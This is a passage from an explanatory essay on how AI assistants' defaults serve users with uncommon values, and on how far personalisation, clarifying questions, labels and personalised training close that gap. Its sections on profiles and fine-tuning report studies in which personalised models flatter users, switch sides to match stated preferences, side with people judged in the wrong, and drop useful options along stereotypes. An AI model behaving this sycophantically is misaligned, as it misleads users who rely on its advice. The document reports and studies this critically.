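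This benefit depends on the developer collecting the work of people who don't use its product. That is plausible for a novelist who publishes online, but not for the woman if she talks to her sister and writes to the company by hand. When people like her leave, the developer also loses their ratings, corrections and complaints. Suppose 10 of 100 users are far from the default and everyone gives the same amount of feedback. If five of those ten leave, their group's share of the feedback falls from 10% to about 5%, and the developer may conclude that the default suits almost everyone.

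Castro and colleagues neither model nor measure this loss, so their results can't show whether it outweighs the benefit of the extra variety. A wary user who keeps using the AI and corrects it avoids this loss, because her corrections show where the default was wrong. How much her corrections help other users depends on whether the developer trains on them.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, are less pessimistic about retraining. In their model, each writer has a preferred style, and her actual style settles at a mixture of this and the AI's, weighted by how strongly she conforms. If everyone conforms to the same degree, retraining the AI on their writing moves the shared style but doesn't make writers more alike than a fixed AI would. Retraining causes no death spiral because writers can always draw on their own style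 to the same extent. In the model of Castro and colleagues, by contrast, users find it harder to get what they want as the range of the AI's output narrows.

The formula for the shared style also shows how much one author can change it by ignoring the AI. Suppose nine authors prefer to use a phrase in 10% of their paragraphs, a tenth prefers to use it in 50%, and the AI learns equally from all ten. If everyone takes 80% of their style from the AI, its own rate settles at 14%. If only the tenth author ignores the AI, its rate rises to about 24%. But if the developer never collects her writing, the AI's rate falls to 10% and she has no influence on the others.

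Writers in this model may conform more than is good for the group. Each gains from sounding clear and fluent to readers and reviewers, but ignores how much others value her distinctive style. Thejaswi and colleagues call the resulting loss the "price of monoculture", and show that it can grow without limit when people care much more about variety than about being true to their own style. The model deals with style, not values, and they tested it only on simulated data. They also note that some convergence is useful, because shared conventions make writing easier to understand.

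If the model is roughly right, an author with an unusual style helps others by writing and publishing in her own words. But refusing to ask an AI about visa rules doesn't help them, because her question would have added nothing distinctive to anyone's writing.

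## How far personalisation closes the gap

A user poorly served by an assistant's defaults can try to steer its answers instead of doubting it or giving it up. In Castro and colleagues' model, steering is already the better choice for most such users, but they have to explain themselves again for every task. Personalisation could save them most of that work.

She can write standing instructions, such as "treat my parents' care as fixed and plan around it", or give the assistant a persona, for example by asking it to answer as an aunt from her home town would. She can also fill in a profile or let the assistant remember earlier chats. The assistant can also ask her questions before it answers. Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISM-X* that commercial assistants typically personalise by adding text about the user to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the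 user's message. The model stays the same for everyone. Developers can go further and fine-tune a model, using people's ratings of its answers to change its internal weights.

Castro and colleagues' formulas give an idea of how much a stored explanation could help. If one explanation serves for ten similar tasks, each task takes a tenth of the communication effort, and λ falls from 1 to 0.1. The smallest possible loss per task then falls from 1.12 to about 0.21 for a user at distance 2, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for a user at distance 0.5, so the difference between the two almost disappears.

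That is the best case, because it assumes she wants the same thing in all ten tasks and the assistant gives her explanation the right weight each time. The first assumption is plausible for some preferences. Of the 530 people in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, 92% agreed that a description of how AI should behave, which they had written two years earlier, still reflected what they wanted. The second is more doubtful. The woman with the job offer wants her parents to count heavily when she asks about moving abroad, but not when she asks for a pasta recipe.

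### When the assistant asks

Park, Donahue and Raghavan, in *When to Ask a Question*, model an assistant that can ask the user about her preferences before it does a task. The task has n details, each with two options. Users come from two clusters with opposite tastes, such as travellers who prefer museums and travellers who prefer cafés. On each detail, a user departs from her cluster's taste with probability p. The assistant knows p and the size of each cluster, but not which cluster she belongs to. It asks about k details and guesses the rest. Her score is

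score = n − k − B

where B is the number of wrong guesses. Answering a question therefore costs her as much as one wrong detail.

Because preferences are correlated, the assistant can learn something about all the other details from one answer. To get the highest average score, it works out which cluster the user probably belongs to and fills in everything to suit that cluster. The table shows expected scores calculated from the model for a task with ten details, p = 5% and a minority of 10%.

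| | No questions | One question |
|---|---|---|
| User in the majority | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| User in the minority | 0.5 | 8.1 |
| Average | 8.6 | 8.1 |

An assistant that maximises the average asks no questions. A question would greatly improve the result for the one user in ten in the minority, but the other nine would each lose 1.4 points, partly because an unusual answer sometimes leads the assistant to put them in the wrong cluster. If the clusters were the same size, one question would raise the average from 5.0 to 8.1. Questions also help more in bigger tasks. With 30 details and the same 10% minority, asking two questions gives a slightly higher average than asking none.

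The researchers then give more weight to users with low scores, using a parameter γ that is 0 when only the average counts. As γ rises, the assistant starts to hedge, for example by planning a trip with some museums and some cafés. It may also ask more questions, but it asks fewer again when γ is very high. If only the worst-off user counts, questions can't help, because however many the assistant asks, some rare user will disagree with every remaining guess and score zero.

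Park, Donahue and Raghavan also tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the rest as not liked, and each question as 0.3 of a wrong guess. The best number of questions was four when only the average mattered, nine when γ was 5 and ten when γ was 10. With ten questions the assistant has nothing left to guess, so everyone scores exactly 7 out of 10, but the average is lower than with four questions.

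A real user can ask the assistant to question her instead of waiting for it to decide whether to ask. If the minority user in the table requests a question, she can expect 8.1 instead of 0.5, and her majority colleague can keep his 9.5. This avoids the conflict between them, but only if she suspects that the default won't suit her. The assistant also has to ask about the right things. In the model, every detail reveals her cluster equally well, but a real assistant could ask the woman about salary, climate and career goals and never learn about her parents.

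The model also assumes that answering questions takes everyone the same effort, which the researchers list as a limitation. The woman would need longer to explain her family than her colleague would to say that he wants to go.

### Naming a country or a group

A label is quicker to give than an explanation. To test the effect of a country label, Wedgwood and colleagues added one of three phrases to their survey questions. The table shows how much closer each phrase brought the models' answers to those of people in the country, on the scale from 0 to 1. A negative number means the answers moved further away.

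| Model | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How do you think someone from… would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The distances started between 0.31 and 0.37, so even the best result removed only about a fifth of the gap. Telling the model where the user came from helped least. This is partly reasonable, because the model was still prompted for its own view and never told to adapt to the user. But people who mention their country in passing don't usually ask the model to adapt either.

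Asking for a forecast worked best for three of the four models, which supports the idea that models contain more information about other people's values than their default answers reflect. The woman could try to use this information by first asking how people in her home town would see the job offer, then asking for advice that takes their view seriously. Wedgwood and colleagues didn't test whether a good forecast leads to better advice.

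The labels worked best where a country differs from the defaults in well-known ways. Forecasts for Jordan, Egypt, India and China improved the most, and religion was the easiest subject. Forecasts for Britain, Canada and the United States improved little, and Qwen's forecasts for them got worse. None of the three smaller models made for Arabic, Russian and Hindi was better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini at forecasting its own region's answers.

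A country label can also make an assistant's answers fit a user's values less well if she is unusual in her own country. If a secular Jordanian tells an assistant where she is from, its answers may become more religious, even though its default answers were already close to her views.

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, studied this problem in older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They asked the models to write statements as a member of a certain group who held a certain opinion, such as a political liberal who supports more military spending. For political groups, 92.5% of the statements expressed the assigned opinion when it was typical of the group, but only 75.9% did when it was unusual. In the unusual cases, the models sometimes wrote the stereotypical opinion even though the prompt had stated the opposite. Across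 politics, race and gender, the models were 9.7% less steerable towards unusual combinations of group and opinion than towards typical ones.

Liu, Diab and Fried calculate that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

Newer models probably follow a stated opinion more reliably. Even GPT-3.5 showed almost no gap on race and gender, though its gap on politics was still more than 16 points. Models have more trouble correctly inferring what a user hasn't stated. In 2026, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that six models still got group differences in emotional expression backwards. A user will therefore probably do better by stating the priority that matters ("I need to live near my parents") than by naming a group and hoping the assistant infers it.

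### What a profile does to advice

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how 13 models behave when they have a lot of information about the user. They gave the models a profile with ten attributes (including age, profession, health and preferences), relevant passages from earlier conversations, or both.

One test used 100 requests for advice and 50 user profiles. For each request, the researchers pooled the models' suggestions, about 20 in all, and identified which ones would be useful to each user. They measured how many of the useful suggestions each reply included. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4-mini and its sycophancy score.

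| | No personal information | Profile | Earlier conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful options included | 86.5% | 46.9% | 85.1% | 39.1% |
| Resistance to sycophancy (0 to 100) | 99.5 | 64.6 | 71.9 | 20.3 |

When given both kinds of information, the model left out more than half of the options that would have been useful to that user. Larger models did no better. The share fell from 87.4% to 35.1% for GPT-5.4, and from 86.2% to 34.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

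The omissions also varied with attributes such as gender, age and physical health, and the researchers concluded that these omissions amplified social stereotypes. If the woman's profile describes her as an eldest daughter with ageing parents, the assistant might stop mentioning that she could take the job and bring her parents with her, because that option doesn't fit the stereotype of such a daughter.

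A higher sycophancy score means more resistance to sycophancy. Another language model compares the personalised reply with a general one and rates how far it has shifted towards what the user already prefers. GPT-5.4-mini's fall from 99.5 to 20.3 means its replies moved a long way towards the user's preferences. In a related experiment, the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, and 94.8% of the replies switched sides.

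Someone poorly served by the defaults may want some of this drift. If she asks how to weigh her parents against her career, a reply that starts from her own priorities suits her better, although the benchmark could count it as sycophantic. Drift is harmful when she asks whether a contract is fair or whether she has treated her sister badly. The researchers tested something like the sister question, using online posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash took the poster's side 67.5% of the time without a profile, and more often with one. Many of the other test questions didn't require personal information, so the benchmark is better evidence about personalisation where it isn't needed than where it might help.

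Wang and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, in which the model first checks whether the personal information is needed. This greatly reduced irrelevant references to the user. But GPT-5.4-mini still included only 45.4% of the useful options, and its resistance to sycophancy rose only to 48.0. A user who wants the missing options would probably do better to ask again with her profile and memory switched off, and compare the answers.

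### Five days with a personalised adviser

The benchmark used constructed requests and profiles, so it can't show how people react to a personalised assistant. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied this at Google DeepMind with 992 people, who talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned them to an assistant with no personal information, one with summaries of their earlier conversations, or one with a summary of a long survey they had completed beforehand.

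People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the assistant or regret sharing information with it more. In a separate task, it didn't make them accept more of the assistant's impossible suggestions either. Repeated use seems to have mattered more than personalisation, since people in all three groups came to feel closer to the assistant and to find it more competent and useful.

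After one session, people were less willing to take a personalised assistant's advice than an ordinary assistant's, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the survey group. The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when an assistant seems to know them too soon. That can't fully explain the result, because the memory group's assistant had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that its instructions also differed from the ordinary assistant's, which may have affected its advice. Willingness rose over the week in every group, most steeply in the survey group.

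The study didn't test whether personalised advice suited people's values better, so it provides little evidence of how much of the gap personalisation closes. It does suggest that users don't automatically trust an assistant more because it knows about them. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports a similar result from 407 people who discussed a fictional flood-defence budget with GPT-5.4. In some conversations, the assistant explained its points using the person's work, studies or hobbies. This personalisation didn't detectably change how many people followed the assistant, and it had no indirect effect through trust. An analogy from someone's hobby is superficial personalisation, though, and a user might react differently to an assistant that understood her priorities.

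### Whether nobody loses

Some researchers want developers to build individual preferences into training. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that current training serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. Gârbacea calls personalisation "a genuine Pareto improvement", meaning people with minority preferences gain and nobody else loses.

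*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to test this claim. It studies reward models, which developers use to train assistants. A reward model predicts which of two answers a user will prefer. The table shows how often reward models trained with different methods predicted correctly for users with rare and common preferences on two benchmarks, Personal-LLM and DSP.

| Training method | Personal-LLM: rare | Personal-LLM: common | DSP: rare | DSP: common |
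|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| GPO (personalised) | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF (personalised) | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on rare preferences | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Personalised training can leave people with rare preferences worse off. On Personal-LLM, GPO was right only 34% of the time for these users, compared with 57% for the standard method and 50% for a coin toss. It presumably often predicted that they would like what most people like. Zhao and colleagues explain that common preferences make up more of the training data and provide more consistent signals, so they can dominate even a model that can treat users differently. Giving rare preferences extra weight helped a lot, but on DSP it lowered accuracy for the majority by 2.4 percentage points.

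PAFO, the researchers' own method, trains a specialist model for each group and then trains one model to imitate whichever specialist fits the user. It comes very close to Gârbacea's ideal. Compared with standard training, accuracy for rare preferences rose by 18 points on one benchmark and 43 on the other, while the majority gained on the first and lost less than 0.1 points on the second. Predictions on Personal-LLM were still 16 points less accurate for people with rare preferences than for the majority. It is therefore possible for nobody to lose, at least for predictions, but this depends on the method and doesn't mean everyone is served equally well.

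Kirk and colleagues tested personalised training with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier. The participants chatted with four versions of an assistant based on Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated a version fine-tuned on their own earlier ratings 5.8 points higher than the generic model, and a version fine-tuned on everyone's combined ratings 4.3 points higher. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on a diverse group of people, and adapting to the individual added only about 1.5 points.

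A version given a written description of the user scored 3.6 points below the generic model, largely because its answers were shorter. The researchers expect such descriptions to work better with the strongest models. The main results are averages, so they don't show whether people with unusual preferences gained more or less than others.

The ratings may also overstate the benefits of personalisation. Fine-tuning made the models more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend, and participants gave higher ratings for both traits. A user could therefore rate a personalised assistant more highly because it flatters her, yet make worse decisions with it and end up worse off by her own considered values.

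A simulation by Thejaswi and colleagues is more encouraging about the variety of people's writing. Variety fell from 0.175 to about 0.057 when writers shared a model, but returned to 0.171 when each had a fully personalised one. The personalised models all started from the same default, though, so writers became more alike at first and only later drifted back towards their own styles. If real assistants behave similarly, new users will be the most exposed to the default.

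### Who can afford to be known

All of these methods need information about the user. Someone who expects an assistant to misunderstand her has little reason to provide it, so she gets an answer close to the default, which confirms her distrust. Her distrust is accurate, but it also helps keep the answers bad.

The five-day study suggests that repeated use may weaken this cycle. In every group, people revealed more about themselves from one session to the next, and the increase was fastest with the assistant that remembered earlier conversations. People in that group shared an average of 3.3 pieces of personal information per conversation, compared with 3.0 in the group without personalisation, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They didn't report being more open, so they may not have realised how much they were sharing.

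However, Akbulut and colleagues paid their participants to talk about their relationships. They also excluded 82 people who had left very many survey questions blank or given suspiciously uniform answers. Most of these people were probably careless, but the study probably still missed some of the people least willing to talk about themselves. The results also don't show that trust caused the extra disclosure, since both could have grown as people got used to the assistant.

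A user who doesn't answer the assistant's questions can also affect others who share her preferences, just as a user who leaves can. In the ten-detail example, there are 90 majority users and 10 minority users. If only four of the minority users answer questions, an assistant that estimates cluster sizes from the people who answer will count 90 majority users and four minority users. About 4.5 of the 90 will give a minority-type answer because of an odd individual taste, compared with 3.8 of the four. After one such answer, the assistant will therefore conclude that the user probably belongs to the majority. The four minority users who answered can then expect a score of about 0.5 instead of 8.1. A second question would usually identify them, but everyone would have to answer it.

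Some people have good reasons not to tell an AI system about themselves. Gârbacea warns that systems can infer political views, health conditions and sexual orientation from preferences that seem harmless, such as how someone likes to communicate. An employer, a government or a relative with access to the account could misuse a stored profile. For most people a leak would be embarrassing, but someone whose views are unpopular where she lives could lose her job or her family's support.

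The people who would gain most from disclosure aren't always those who risk most. The gain depends on how far a user's values are from the model's default, while the risk depends on how people around her regard those values. A Chinese daughter with conventional views about duty to parents could gain a lot by explaining them, and her neighbours would probably approve. A secular woman in a religious town may already get advice that suits her, so she has little reason to disclose her views. Disclosure has both the largest benefit and the largest risk for people whose values are far from the default and unpopular locally, such as members of a small religious group that their neighbours distrust.

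People seem to prefer having control over what an assistant knows. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study gave an average acceptability rating of 74.2 out of 100 to methods that use preferences people state or show by rating answers, and 52.5 to methods that infer things from sources such as chat history or psychological traits. Gârbacea proposes that users should be able to see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, and that personalisation on value-laden subjects should require these safeguards. These controls would reduce the risk, but users would still have to trust the company to apply them.

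A user can often avoid much of the risk by describing what she needs without explaining why. The woman with the job offer can say that she must be able to reach her parents within a day, and leave out her religion, her nationality and her father's diagnosis. Leaving these out also makes the assistant less likely to stereotype her. This doesn't work when the sensitive fact is the subject of the question. A man who wants advice on telling his parents that he has left their religion has to reveal this to the assistant or ask someone else.
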